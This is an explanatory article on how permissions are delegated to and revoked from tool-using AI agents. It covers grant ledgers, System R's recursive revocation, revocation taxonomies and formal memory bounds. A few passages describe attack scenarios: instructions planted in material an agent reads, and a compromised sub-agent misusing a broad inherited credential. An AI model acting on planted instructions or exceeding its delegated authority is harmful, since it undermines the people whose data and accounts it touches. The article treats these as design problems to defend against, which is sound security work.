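# Delegating and revoking permissions for AI agents that use tools, and what is lost when the history of grants is lost

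## Agents, tools and delegated permissions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by operating other software, for example to read and send email, edit code in a shared repository, query a database or book a flight. Most of these actions need permission. A person may lend the agent access to an account, a company may set up an account for it, or another agent may give it part of a job and the access it needs to do that part. People also revoke permissions when an employee leaves, a contract ends or a plan changes. Whether an agent may still act after that is a question of access control, a branch of computer security that has dealt with granting and revoking rights since the 1970s.

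Agents complicate delegation because chains of grants form quickly, often between programs that run for seconds, and the text an agent works from rarely keeps a full history of who permitted what. The range of things agents can do is also growing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol.

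### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, which are operations it may request, and specifies the form each request must take. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request (a tool call) that names the tool and supplies the arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The surrounding software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation.

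Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from its instructions and the user's request and sends it to the model. If the model outputs a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends it back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

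Because of this design, ordinary code can refuse a request before it is executed, and the model has only text to go on when it chooses an action. In Codex, a message near the start of the conversation describes which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access and when it must ask the user before running a command. If the user changes those settings partway through, the software normally leaves the old message in place and appends a new one in the same format. The description is separate from the actual restrictions, which Codex applies only to its own command-line tool. Tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

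Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take in and produce in one query. Each round of the loop resends the whole conversation with something added, so a long job fills the window. The usual remedy is context compaction, which replaces the older part of the working text with a shorter summary. Codex does this automatically once the conversation passes a set length. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version for Claude in which the model writes the summary. Developers can keep the latest turns word for word, and Anthropic suggests supplying custom summarising instructions when "the default summary drops something a later turn needs". Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a cruder method that deletes old tool results by rule.

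It can be hard to find out what a compaction kept. OpenAI's system may return some earlier items unchanged, but the item that carries the rest is encrypted, and OpenAI's *Compaction* calls it "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". An operator therefore cannot read that item to check whether it still records that a permission was withdrawn.

Long-term memory also shortens the record of past events. Agents need it because a new session normally starts with an empty context window. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists two things that carry over between sessions in its coding agent, instructions that people write and notes that the model writes for itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that the model can create, edit and reread in later conversations, and recommends memory for information that must survive compaction. Research systems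 often go further. *RecMem* (2026) surveys designs in which a model runs every turn, or every few turns, to compress the raw exchange into facts and summaries. Such a system can store an approval for one export, valid until Friday, as "exports approved".

### Principals, grants and the ledger

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability". People, organisations, services and agents can all be principals. A permission is a particular form of access, such as reading a file rather than writing to it.

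A grant is a recorded act by which one principal gives another a permission. A grant is a delegation when the giver holds the permission only because someone else granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder called passing access on in this way "propagation". Many authors also use "delegation" for an owner's first grant. Revocation is the withdrawal of a grant, with whatever consequences the system's rules attach to it.

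Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines whether that principal may do what it asks. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent can prove its identity and hold a valid credential but still lack the delegated authority for a particular request. They therefore authorize each tool call separately, asking whose authority the agent is exercising, for what task and through which chain of grants.

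Tracing a permission back to its source requires a record of the chain of grants. An authorization ledger is a trusted record of grants, their dependencies on one another, their validity periods and their revocations. Ordinary system logs seldom contain all of this. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, gives an example with a shared computer. Alice has allowed Bob to read one of her files. Bob wants Carol to see it too, so he asks Alice, and Alice adds Carol to the list of permitted readers. The list is accurate and the log shows that Alice made the change, but neither records Bob's request. If Carol misuses the file, Alice has no record that leads back to Bob. If Bob later asks Alice to remove Carol, she can rely only on her memory to decide whether he is entitled to ask.

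### Three ways for an agent to hold a permission

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent the user's own credential, such as a password, a credit card number or a logged-in session. The service then treats the agent as the user. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation and compare it to lending a friend your secret code for a night club. You cannot shut the friend out without changing your own code, and the club cannot tell which of you came in. They use "delegation" only for access that the owner can revoke separately and the system can attribute to whoever used it.

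Alternatively, the agent has its own identity, and a person or organisation grants permissions to that identity. Companies already do this for ordinary software. Under SPIFFE, an established standard, each running program gets a cryptographic identity that is renewed automatically. Permissions can then be revoked for the agent alone. But Bucci and colleagues argue that an agent that exists for a few seconds cannot be held accountable, so the identity that matters in a dispute is that of whoever gave the agent its task, or perhaps that of the model's provider.

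Finally, one agent can grant a permission to another. Systems in which a main agent splits a job among sub-agents depend on this. Each sub-agent should receive a separate grant, no broader than its part of the work, and a standard called OAuth Token Exchange can be used to issue it a credential that records the delegation chain. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reports that common practice falls short of this. Of the four widely used agent frameworks it examined, three (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) had no built-in way to limit what a sub-agent may do, and the Model Context Protocol had a partial one. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scenario only in LangGraph; for the others, they inspected code or read the specification. Both work for a company that sells a product in this area, but the finding is still easy to believe because none of the three frameworks is presented as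 an authorization system.

They say that the main agent usually passes one broad credential down the chain unchanged instead. In their simulation, an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent with that credential could reach all 8,100, while one with a grant limited to its task could reach 1.5 on average. Both numbers follow more or less directly from the environment's setup, so they illustrate the two arrangements but are little evidence of how much damage real deployments suffer.

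Bucci and colleagues think that forbidding agents to delegate at all backfires. A principal barred from delegating can still share its secret or relay requests on another's behalf, and then the audit trail no longer shows who did what.

### The export agent

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which an organisation allows a manager agent to export customer data. The manager agent passes this permission on to an export agent, which schedules an export. Suppose also that the customer records are in a database hosted by another company, so the export agent has to show that company's service some proof of permission.

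```
organisation ──grant──> manager agent ──grant──> export agent

:

: request

v

outside service
```

The top line is a graph of grants. In Choi and colleagues' formal version, each right has its own graph, whose points are the principals. The owner of the right is the root *o*, and an arrow *i* → *j* means that *i* granted the right directly to *j*. Under their rules, a principal other than the owner holds the right exactly when a chain of arrows leads from *o* to that principal. Here, such a chain gives the export agent the export right, although the organisation has never dealt with the agent directly. The dotted line is a request, which gives nobody a right. Surapani and colleagues insist on keeping the graph of authority separate from any diagram of how requests and data travel, because the two often have different shapes.

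A ledger for this case could have two entries. The dates are invented, and the columns are close to those that Choi and colleagues use in their experiments.

| Grant | From | To | Right | Depends on | Valid | Revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | organisation | manager agent | export customer data; may delegate | nothing (owner's grant) | 1 Oct to 31 Dec | no |
| G2 | manager agent | export agent | export customer data | G1 | 5 Oct to 31 Oct | no |

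Their ledger rules allow the manager agent to issue G2 only if G1 is in force at that moment, permits further delegation and covers the whole period of the new grant. A plain list of permissions has no "Depends on" column, so it would contain one line for each of the two agents that may export but would not show that G2 depends on G1.

If the organisation revokes G1 while the export is still waiting to run, three questions arise that must be answered separately.

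One concerns what the agent believes it may do, which in practice depends on what its context window and memory contain. The export agent's context may still include the manager agent's instruction but no message about the revocation. The agent may never have received that message, or may have lost it when its context was compacted.

Another question is whether G2 is still valid according to the record. If the ledger is complete, it shows that G1 was revoked and that G2 depended on G1, and the system's revocation rules determine whether G2 is revoked too. The correct answer can therefore be worked out from the ledger and the rules, even if the agent has never read the ledger.

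The outside service may check the ledger at each request, or it may honour a credential until the credential expires. If it relies on the credential, the export can go through after everyone in the organisation believes the permission has ended. The service can also refuse an export that the ledger still permits. A check outside the model, between the agent's request and its execution, can use the ledger to allow or block the action, but it does not correct what is in the agent's context.

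### The case for authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) starts from the position of the outside service that an agent uses. A user can tell an agent in its prompt what not to do, and the company that runs the agent can block particular websites, but the service doesn't learn about the agent's limits from either measure. In the paper's example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials. The portal treats it as a physician with full abilities and gives it every record, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a routine caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the login had included the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

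South and colleagues want a service to be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs for specific actions. They propose to build this on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which people already use to let a calendar application read their airline bookings or to log in to one site with an account from another. The user first proves their identity to an identity provider and registers the agent there. The agent then works with three signed credentials, or tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The third, the delegation token, is new. It carries the user's signature, refers to the other two tokens and states what the agent may do. It should also specify an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether it has been revoked.

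Much of the paper is about how to specify what an agent may do. Plain language is convenient and can express almost anything, but a phrase like "sensitive data" has no fixed meaning, and an attacker can plant instructions in material that the agent reads. South and colleagues conclude that plain language is too unreliable to serve as a permission system on its own. Users who must confirm every step get tired and start clicking yes without looking. In the paper's compromise, the user writes an ordinary sentence (the agent may read and write the project folders but not the financial ones) and a model translates it into formal rules about named resources. The user checks the rules before they take effect. Conventional software then enforces them, so that even an agent under an attacker's influence can reach only the resources the rules allow.

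This is a design proposal that argues from use cases and the record of existing protocols. It leaves open how reliably models translate such sentences, which matters because a mistranslation that the user misses becomes a rule that the software enforces exactly. Its basic argument, that a service cannot respect limits nobody has communicated to it, still seems sound. The proposal's delegation token records a grant from a person to an agent. In the export case the last grant comes from another agent, so a service judging that grant needs evidence of both G1 and G2, and a way to learn if either has been revoked.

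## What it means to revoke a grant

Suppose the organisation in the export example tells an administrator to "revoke the export agent's access". The administrator could have the manager agent withdraw G2, the only grant to the export agent in the ledger. If another department has separately allowed the export agent to export customer data, it can still do so, because withdrawing one grant leaves the others in place.

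To end an agent's right altogether, someone has to withdraw every grant that supports it. Even then, any principal who may delegate the right can grant it again, perhaps by mistake. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, point out this weakness in databases where several people can grant access to the same table. They propose negative authorizations, which are recorded denials that override any permission the user has or later receives, until someone revokes the denial.

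The administrator could also cancel the agent's credential. MITRE's *Credential Revocation*, an entry in a catalogue of security techniques, defines this as permanently deleting credentials so that nobody can use them to authenticate. The grant stays in the ledger, so the agent can resume work as soon as it gets a new credential.

Withdrawing a single grant sounds like the simplest of these operations. It becomes complicated when the recipient has already passed the right on.

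### Recursive revocation in System R

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) addresses this problem in System R, a database IBM was then developing. System R had no central administrator in the usual sense. Whoever created a table held every privilege on it, including reading, inserting and deleting rows, and could grant these privileges to other users. A grantor could add the "grant option", which let the recipient grant the privilege to others. Grantors could revoke only the grants they had made.

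The paper says that after someone revokes a grant, the database's record of permissions must be exactly as if users had made all the other grants, in the same order, but never that one. For example, A creates a table and grants a privilege on it to X with the grant option, and X grants the privilege to Y. If A revokes the grant to X, Y loses the privilege too, because without A's grant the database would have refused X's grant to Y. Revocation changes only the record of permissions and does not undo anything Y has already done with the table.

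Griffiths and Wade wanted to reach this result without tracing every chain of grants. They could not simply leave X's own grants alone whenever X still held the privilege from somebody else, because grants can run in a circle. If X granted the privilege to Y and Y granted it back, then after A revokes its grant to X, X and Y each still hold a grant from the other, although no chain leads from A to either of them.

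One solution is to number all grants in order of time. When someone revokes a grant to X, the algorithm finds the earliest grantable copy of the privilege that X still holds and revokes every grant X made before that time. It then does the same for each user who has just lost a grant. This also handles circular grants. If X granted the privilege to Y and Y later granted it back, Y's grant cannot support X's earlier one.

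In the paper's example, X receives the read and insert privileges from A at time 15, and read and delete from B at time 20. X grants all three to Y at time 25. At time 30, C also grants read and delete to X. B then revokes its grant. Y keeps read and insert, because A's earlier grant supports them. But Y loses delete, because X's only remaining source of delete is C's grant, which came after X's grant to Y. X can still delete rows and could grant Y the privilege again immediately.

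### When a repeated grant matters

A user may grant the same privilege to the same person twice. Griffiths and Wade thought the database should keep the time of the first grant and ignore the second. In 1978 Ronald Fagin showed that this stops some users from exercising or granting privileges they should have.

Suppose that, under the paper's rules, P grants a right to A at time 1, and A grants it to B at time 2. Q also grants the right to A at time 3. A grants it to B again at time 4, but the database discards the repeat. P then revokes its grant. The algorithm removes B's right because the recorded grant to B, from time 2, predates A's remaining grant, from time 3. But if P had never made its grant, A's grant to B at time 2 would have failed and the one at time 4 would have succeeded, so by the paper's definition B should still have the right.

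Keeping only the later time doesn't work either, because B may have passed the right on between the two grants. The database would then treat B's grant as older than the grant that authorized it. Fagin fixed this by letting the database keep several grants of the same kind between the same two users, and he proved the modified mechanism correct. Whether a repeated grant matters depends on the revocation rule. Choi and colleagues also ignore repeats in their formal model, which is harmless there because their rules depend on which grants exist, not their order in time.

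### One revocation under three rules

A simpler version of the case, without the repeated grant, shows how much the rules can differ. P and Q each hold a right independently. P grants it to A, A grants it to B, and then Q grants it to A. When P revokes its grant, A still has the right from Q.

Under System R's time-order rule, B loses the right because A could not have granted it to B at the time without P's grant.

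If a right lasts as long as any chain of grants supports it, as in the graph model of Choi and colleagues, B keeps the right because a chain still runs through Q and A.

Under a named-parent rule, each delegated grant records the grant it depends on. If A's grant to B names P's grant as its parent, B loses the right when P revokes that parent grant, whatever other grants A holds. Griffiths and Wade offered an optional version in which users attach a label to a grant and to the grants made under it. The ledger of Choi and colleagues always ties each delegated grant permanently to one parent, and the grant has effect only while its parent does.

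The time-order and named-parent rules agree in this case, but for different reasons. They part if Q's grant comes earlier:

| Rule | Q grants to A after A grants to B | Q grants to A before A grants to B |
|---|---|---|
| Time order | B loses the right | B keeps the right |
| Surviving chain | B keeps the right | B keeps the right |
| Named parent (P's grant) | B loses the right | B loses the right |

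The argument for the surviving-chain rule is that removing B's right achieves little when A can grant it again a moment later. That is reasonable if A would do so, but A may have made the grant only because P wanted a particular job done. Griffiths and Wade illustrate this difficulty with a chain of management, in which a superior gives a subordinate a privilege to pass on to someone else. Without labels, the superior's power to take it back depends on whether, and when, a third party has made a grant to the subordinate. The superior cannot predict the outcome because they cannot inspect the subordinate's other grants.

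Agents often receive permissions for a single job, which favours the named-parent rule. The manager agent passed on the export right because the organisation wanted a certain export. If another department later gives the manager agent the same right for a different purpose, that doesn't justify the first export. The drawback is that whoever makes the grant has to choose its parent. If A had equally good grants from P and Q and happened to name P's, B loses the right when P's grant is revoked, even though A could properly have given it under Q's. The rules also differ in what history the system must keep.

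### A classification of revocations

*Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies existing database revocation schemes along three dimensions, called propagation, dominance and resilience. Each dimension has two options, so there are eight schemes. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) gives exact definitions.

Propagation concerns whether a revocation also affects the people and agents to whom the recipient has passed the right. If the organisation revokes G1 globally, both the manager agent and the export agent lose the export right. If it revokes G1 locally, only the manager agent loses it. The system then replaces the manager agent's grant to the export agent with one directly from the organisation, because every grantor must have a chain of grants from the owner.

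Dominance concerns whether revoking one grant also removes other grants to the same recipient. Suppose the manager agent has granted the export right to the export agent and to a reporting agent, and the reporting agent has also granted it to the export agent. The manager agent then revokes its own grant to the export agent. A weak revocation leaves the reporting agent's grant in place, so the export agent can still export. A strong revocation removes that grant as well, because the reporting agent's own right came only through the manager agent. If the reporting agent also held the right through a separate chain of grants from the organisation, its grant would stay even under a strong revocation. Every principal's right comes through the owner, so a strong revocation by the owner removes every grant of the right to the recipient.

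Resilience describes whether a revocation deletes a grant or blocks it. After a deletion, anyone entitled to grant the right can grant it again immediately. A negative revocation blocks the old grant by adding a denial, and leaves the grant in the record. An organisation that suspects its manager agent of following an attacker's instructions could block the agent while it investigates and lift the denial later.

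Systems differ in how much a denial blocks. Hagström and colleagues left open whether a denial or a permission should take precedence when the two conflict. Cramer and colleagues let a denial block only permissions from the same grantor and anything that depends on them. In the model of Bertino and colleagues, a denial also blocks permissions from other grantors. *Revocation in the privilege calculus* applied the classification to authority certificates, where resilience did not apply.

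The 2001 classification was rather informal. Aucher and others published the first formal version in 2011, defining each of the eight schemes separately. Cramer and colleagues instead formalised the dimensions and ran the result in IDP, a system that can execute a logical specification as a program. Their central notion is a rooted delegation chain, a sequence of principals that starts with the owner, in which each principal has granted the next both the right and permission to delegate it. A principal may delegate only if such a chain leads to it.

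The surviving-chain rule then corresponds to the type of revocation called a weak global delete. The system deletes the revoked grant, then deletes every grant made by a principal who has lost their last chain, repeating this second step until no such grants remain. In the case of P, Q, A and B, it stops after deleting the revoked grant because A still has a chain through Q.

Writing the schemes out this way exposed some questionable consequences. For example, a strong global delete can take a right away from someone who has a valid chain of grants that avoids the distrusted principal, because they also have a chain that goes through that principal. Cramer and colleagues doubt that anyone would want this in a real system.

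Cramer and Casini describe a timing problem in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*. A has granted a right to both B and C. B is about to grant C the same right, and A is about to perform a strong global delete against B. If A acts first, C is unaffected. If B acts first, C also loses access, even though A had no objection to C having it. This may rarely happen among people, but it is harder to dismiss among programs that make and withdraw grants within seconds.

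Revocations can also be wrong. Suppose A lets C make strong revocations, C deletes B's grant, and A later decides that C should not have been trusted. Taking away C's power does not restore B's grant, because there is no record of the deletion. Cramer and Casini therefore record every strong revocation as a denial, so that B's right can return when C loses the power to revoke.

SQL, the standard language for databases, has two keywords for handling dependent grants. A REVOKE command with CASCADE also removes the grants that depended on the revoked one. With RESTRICT, the database rejects the whole command if it would leave dependent grants without support, so the original permission stays in force until someone deals with the dependent grants. A local revocation, by contrast, goes ahead and preserves the dependants' access. Bertino and colleagues wanted databases to offer non-cascading revocation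 as well as the cascading kind. System R strongly influenced later databases, and Purdue University's *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, an undated set of lecture slides, describes System R's grant and revoke mechanism as essentially unchanged in the databases in use when the slides were written.

### A right restored the next day

A manager gives six team members access to a customer database, and none of them has access any other way. On Monday the organisation revokes the manager's right to the database, and on Tuesday it grants the right again.

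Suppose a manager who has passed on a right through six grants loses that right on Monday and regains it through a new grant on Tuesday. Under a cascading rule, the system deletes the six grants on Monday, and they do not come back. Choi and colleagues also describe a persistent-edge rule, under which the system deletes only the grant to the manager and keeps the other six on record. Those six have no effect while the manager lacks the right, and work again once the manager regains it. A strict named-parent rule also keeps the six grants on record, but they remain without effect after Tuesday because they still name the manager's old grant as their parent.

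If Monday's revocation was a clerical mistake, there is a good case for reviving the sub-grants, because the team's work has not changed. After a cascade, the manager has to remember and reissue every grant. Bertino and colleagues add that a cascade also deletes any views (saved queries that users can treat as tables) that needed the revoked privilege. Six grants are easy to reissue, but the members of a large team may have made further grants of their own.

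Revival can restore access by accident, because whoever restores the manager's right on Tuesday may know nothing about the six old grants that come back with it. This matters more as the gap gets longer. After three months, one of the six recipients may have changed jobs, or may have been an agent whose task ended long ago. With a cascade, the new grant gives access only to the manager.

In the model of Choi and colleagues, principals can revoke their grants only while they themselves hold the right. The manager therefore cannot remove an unwanted sub-grant during the interruption, and under the persistent-edge rule, the sub-grant is active again by the time the manager can revoke it. A real system could avoid this by letting an administrator remove inactive grants.

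If the organisation knows on Monday that the interruption is temporary, it can avoid much of the dispute by using a denial. It can block the manager and later lift the block, and because it chose to suspend the right, everybody can expect the sub-grants to return. Cramer and colleagues define an undo operation for this, which also removes any replacement grants that the team used to keep its access during the suspension. If the organisation intended a permanent revocation and then changed its mind, it is safer to review the old grants before reviving any.

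### An employee who leaves

In the other hard case, an employee with permission to delegate has given colleagues and several agents access to a database, all for good reasons. The employee then leaves, and the organisation has to revoke the employee's own access.

Bertino and colleagues use the similar example of a promotion to argue against automatic cascades. The promoted employee needs different permissions, but the coworkers who received permissions from that employee still have the same duties. A cascade deletes the coworkers' grants and everything granted through them, and can stop application programs that relied on those permissions. Cramer and colleagues likewise think it sensible to keep the grants made by an employee who changes position, and to delete those made by someone who has abused their rights. The graph of grants may be identical in the two situations, so a program cannot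 infer the right treatment from it, and the person who revokes the grant has to specify it.

A cascade may still be justified when a trusted employee leaves. The organisation is losing the person who knew why each grant existed, and some grants may have outlived their purpose. A local revocation preserves them all and records the revoker as their grantor, even though the revoker may never have examined them. If the employee was also the only person supervising an agent they had given access to, that agent should probably not keep its access just because the original grant was proper.

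People also tend to notice sooner when too much access is revoked than when too little is. A colleague who loses access will usually complain the same day, while nobody is likely to report that an idle agent can still export customer data. This is a reason to err towards revoking too much when the data are sensitive. It doesn't always hold, because a lost permission can go unnoticed too. A backup program may lose its permission, and nobody may find out until the organisation needs the backup.

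When an employee leaves in ordinary circumstances, a manager usually has time to review the dependent grants, reissue those that people still need, and then revoke the employee's grant with a cascade. SQL's RESTRICT encourages this order because it rejects a revocation that would leave dependent grants unsupported. When an employee or agent is suspected of abuse, waiting for a review leaves the suspect's access in place. The organisation does better to cascade at once and restore the legitimate grants afterwards, even though some legitimate work will stop in the meantime.

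## Why current permissions do not settle what survives a revocation

Suppose an administrator adds a third grant, G3, to the export example. G3 goes directly from the organisation to the export agent and covers the same right to export customer data. The export agent already had that right, so adding G3 does not immediately change what the agent can do. The diagram compares this history with the original one, without G3.

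```
Without G3:   organisation ──> manager agent ──> export agent

With G3:      organisation ──> manager agent ──> export agent
              organisation ────────────────────> export agent
```

The manager agent and the export agent may export in both histories, so the two histories produce the same list of current permissions. They also produce the same reachability table, a fuller record that shows for every pair of principals whether a chain of grants leads from one to the other. With or without G3, the organisation reaches both agents, the manager agent reaches the export agent, and the export agent reaches nobody.

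Now the organisation revokes G1, its grant to the manager agent. The export agent may carry on if G3 exists, but otherwise it has to stop, because its only chain of grants ran through the manager agent.

This result holds under the time-order, surviving-chain and named-parent rules. Under each, the export agent loses the right if there is no G3 and keeps it if there is. Under a local revocation, the export agent would keep the right in both histories, because the manager agent's grant is replaced with one from the organisation.

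Ordinary databases such as PostgreSQL already have to deal with such cases. PostgreSQL's manual page *REVOKE(7)* says that users affected by a cascading revocation "might effectively keep the privilege if it was also granted through other users". According to an older edition of the page, *REVOKE*, the database records who made each grant, so it can work out which users keep the privilege.

### Why one of the two answers must be wrong

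Choi and colleagues build their theory on pairs of histories like this one. Their argument has four premises:

1. The system has kept the same record after both histories.
2. The same revocation follows.
3. Someone then asks the same question, whether the export agent may export.
4. The correct answers are different.

If the system decides only from the record, the revocation and the question, it has identical information in both cases. It must therefore give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

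Answering at random does not help. If the system answers yes with probability *q*, it is wrong with probability *q* when there is no G3 and with probability 1 − *q* when there is. The average error over the two histories is one half for any *q*. Always answering no prevents every unauthorized export, but it also blocks the legitimate export that G3 permits. An organisation with sensitive data may prefer that mistake to an unauthorized export.

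A record can also preserve the difference some of the time. Suppose a model that summarises the history mentions G3 in 40% of its summaries when G3 exists and in none when it doesn't. The best policy is to allow the export only if the summary mentions G3. That policy is wrong 60% of the time when G3 exists and never when it doesn't, so its average error across the two histories is 30%. In general, the lowest possible average error is (1 − *d*)/2, where *d* measures how far the records from the two histories differ (formally, the total variation distance between their probability distributions). Here, *d* is 0.4.

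The agent could query a ledger instead of relying on its own record, which would defeat the first premise if the ledger contains G3 as a separate entry. If the ledger is only a table of current permissions, a query before the revocation returns the same result in both histories. So if the agent doesn't store G3, the outside system it consults must.

The timing of the query also matters, because a valid chain of grants that proves an agent's permission before a revocation may not settle what the agent may do afterwards. Choi and colleagues give an example in which this is true even though only one chain leads to the agent. An organisation has granted a right directly to agents X, Y and Z. In one version, Z has also granted the right to Y. In both versions, the only chain to X is the organisation's direct grant. The organisation then withdraws its grants to X and Y, and Y tries to restore X's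 access by granting it the right. Y can do this only if Z also granted Y the right, because otherwise Y no longer holds it. X's future access therefore depends on a grant that was not part of any chain to X before the revocation.

After the revocation, the ledger can prove whether an agent holds a particular right. To show that the agent holds it, the ledger can supply a chain of grants from the owner to the agent that are all still in force. To show that the agent does not, the ledger can identify a group of principals that includes the owner but not the agent, and prove that nobody in the group has granted the right to anyone outside it. With ten principals besides the owner, the first method requires proof of at most 10 grants, and the second must rule out at most 30. Choi and colleagues prove that this works if the ledger's current graph is authentic and the individual proofs are reliable.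 The next change to the graph may require a new proof.

Another objection is that the agent may still be able to read the full history. The first premise then fails again, because the history mentions G3 in only one of the two cases. If the agent still answers wrongly, missing information is not the reason. The argument applies only once something has removed that difference, such as a compaction or a table that stores only current permissions.

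The organisation could also allow each principal to hold a given right from only one grantor. The system would then refuse or ignore G3 while G2 was in force, so the history with two supporting grants could not arise. This defeats the fourth premise and saves memory, but it has a drawback, discussed below.

### Residual authorization state

A system needs to store only those differences between histories that could affect a later decision. Choi and colleagues call these the residual authorization state. Two histories have the same residual authorization state if every possible future sequence of grants, revocations and uses is valid after both or after neither.

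For a single right, their formal model has three kinds of act: a principal *i* can grant the right to *j*, *i* can withdraw that grant, and *j* can use the right. Granting and withdrawing are valid only if *i* holds the right at the time, and using it is valid only if *j* does. Repeating an existing grant or withdrawing one that does not exist changes nothing. A history is valid if every act in it was valid when it happened.

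Let *x* and *y* be histories and *z* a possible continuation, and write *xz* for *x* followed by *z*. The definition is then:

```
ρ(x) = { z : xz is a valid history }

x and y have the same residual state exactly when ρ(x) = ρ(y)
```

So ρ(*x*) is the set of everything that could validly happen next. In the export example, one possible continuation is that the organisation withdraws its grant to the manager agent and the export agent then uses the right. This continuation is valid only if G3 exists, and that one difference is enough to put the two histories in different residual states.

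Other differences in the history do not matter. If the organisation had made G3 before the manager agent made G2, instead of after, the same grants would exist and, in this model, the same futures would be valid, so a system can safely discard their order.

What a summary of past grants must contain depends on the revocation rule. The order of the grants is part of the residual state under System R's time-order rule, as the case of P, Q, A and B showed, but not under the surviving-chain rule. A named-parent rule requires the link from each delegated grant to its parent.

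The definition also gives the minimum memory a system needs to always decide correctly, which is one internal state for each residual state. This follows from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s for abstract machines that read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it.

If a system is in the same internal state after two histories with different residual states, it will treat every continuation the same way after both. Some continuation is valid after only one of them, so the system will get one case wrong. It therefore needs at least one internal state for each residual state. One for each is also enough. If two histories have the same residual state, their residual states will still match after the same act is added to both, so the system can always work out its next state from its current state and the act.

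Choi and colleagues apply this existing theorem about machines to delegation and count the states. They also show that a randomized system that never makes a mistake needs at least as many states as a deterministic one.

### A chain with shortcuts

With three principals, the reachability table did not show one fact, whether G3 existed. The number of such facts grows quickly as more principals join. Choi and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. In it, the principals are *v*₀, *v*₁, ..., *v*_N, where *v*₀ is the owner and N is the number of other principals.

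In a chain of grants, *v*₀ grants the right to *v*₁, *v*₁ grants it to *v*₂, and so on to the end. Each principal reaches everyone after it and nobody before it.

Next, let any principal also grant the right directly to someone further along the chain, skipping at least one place. Such a shortcut does not change the reachability table, because the chain already connects the two principals. There are N(N + 1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later principal, and the chain uses N of them, which leaves N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts. Each can be present or absent, so 2^(N(N − 1)/2) different graphs have the same reachability table. A valid history can produce each of these graphs, because once the chain is complete, every principal holds the right and can add shortcuts.

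For any two of these graphs, some series of withdrawals must also lead to different permissions. The two graphs differ in at least one shortcut, say the one from *v*ᵢ to *v*ⱼ. If every principal before *v*ⱼ except *v*ᵢ withdraws any grant it has made to *v*ⱼ, then *v*ⱼ can still use the right only in the graph with that shortcut. The withdrawals are all valid, because they remove only grants to *v*ⱼ and leave the chain before it intact.

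If the shortcut exists, *v*ⱼ still holds the right through *v*ᵢ. Otherwise, *v*ⱼ has lost the right, because no earlier principal still has a grant to it and every grant in these graphs goes from an earlier principal to a later one. The same continuation is valid after one history and invalid after the other, so the two graphs have different residual states.

With two principals besides the owner, the only possible shortcut is G3. Adding a reporting agent at the end of the chain makes three shortcuts possible: from the organisation to the export agent, from the organisation to the reporting agent, and from the manager agent to the reporting agent. Each may or may not exist, so eight graphs share one reachability table. To find out whether the manager agent granted the right directly to the reporting agent, the organisation and the export agent can withdraw any grants they made to the reporting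 agent. If the reporting agent can still export, the manager agent's grant exists.

The proof is short enough to check by hand. Choi and colleagues also had a program run the test on every possible set of shortcuts for N from 2 to 5, under both the cascading and the persistent-edge rules. All 21,300 checks agreed with the proof.

### How much memory revocation requires

If nobody can ever revoke a grant, a system only has to remember who holds each right. This takes one bit per principal for each right, so *N* principals and *r* independent rights require *rN* bits. With ten principals and one right, that is 10 bits.

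Who keeps the right after a revocation depends on which individual grants were made. Each of the N principals can receive the right from the owner or from any of the N − 1 other principals, so there are N² possible grants. Under the persistent-edge rule, which keeps grants on record even while their grantor lacks the right, any combination of these grants can occur, because the owner can temporarily grant the right to everyone, let them make the desired grants, and then withdraw the temporary ones.

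Any two different combinations of grants can also be told apart by some later sequence of actions. Suppose only one of them contains a grant from *s* to *t*. If the owner grants the right to everyone except *t*, and everyone except *s* then withdraws any grant to *t*, *t* can use the right only if the grant from *s* exists. There are therefore 2^(N²) residual states for each right, and the system needs *r*N² bits, or 100 bits for ten principals and one right.

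A cascading rule deletes the grants of anyone who has lost the right, so some combinations of grants cannot occur. With two principals besides the owner, 11 of the 16 combinations remain, and with three, 332 of 512. Beyond three principals, the excluded share shrinks rapidly. With ten, the number of bits needed to identify the combination is less than a fiftieth of a bit below 100.

For the chain, at least 45 of these bits can remain unknown to someone who has the complete reachability table, by the chain-and-shortcuts theorem. If the organisation has instead granted the right directly to each of ten agents and none of them has passed it on, the table reveals every grant.

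With 1,000 principals and one right, the storage required grows from 1,000 bits without revocation to a million with it. A single reachability table can leave at least 499,500 bits undetermined. A database can easily store a million bits, about 125 kilobytes, but that is far more than anyone would want in a summary that a language model has to read.

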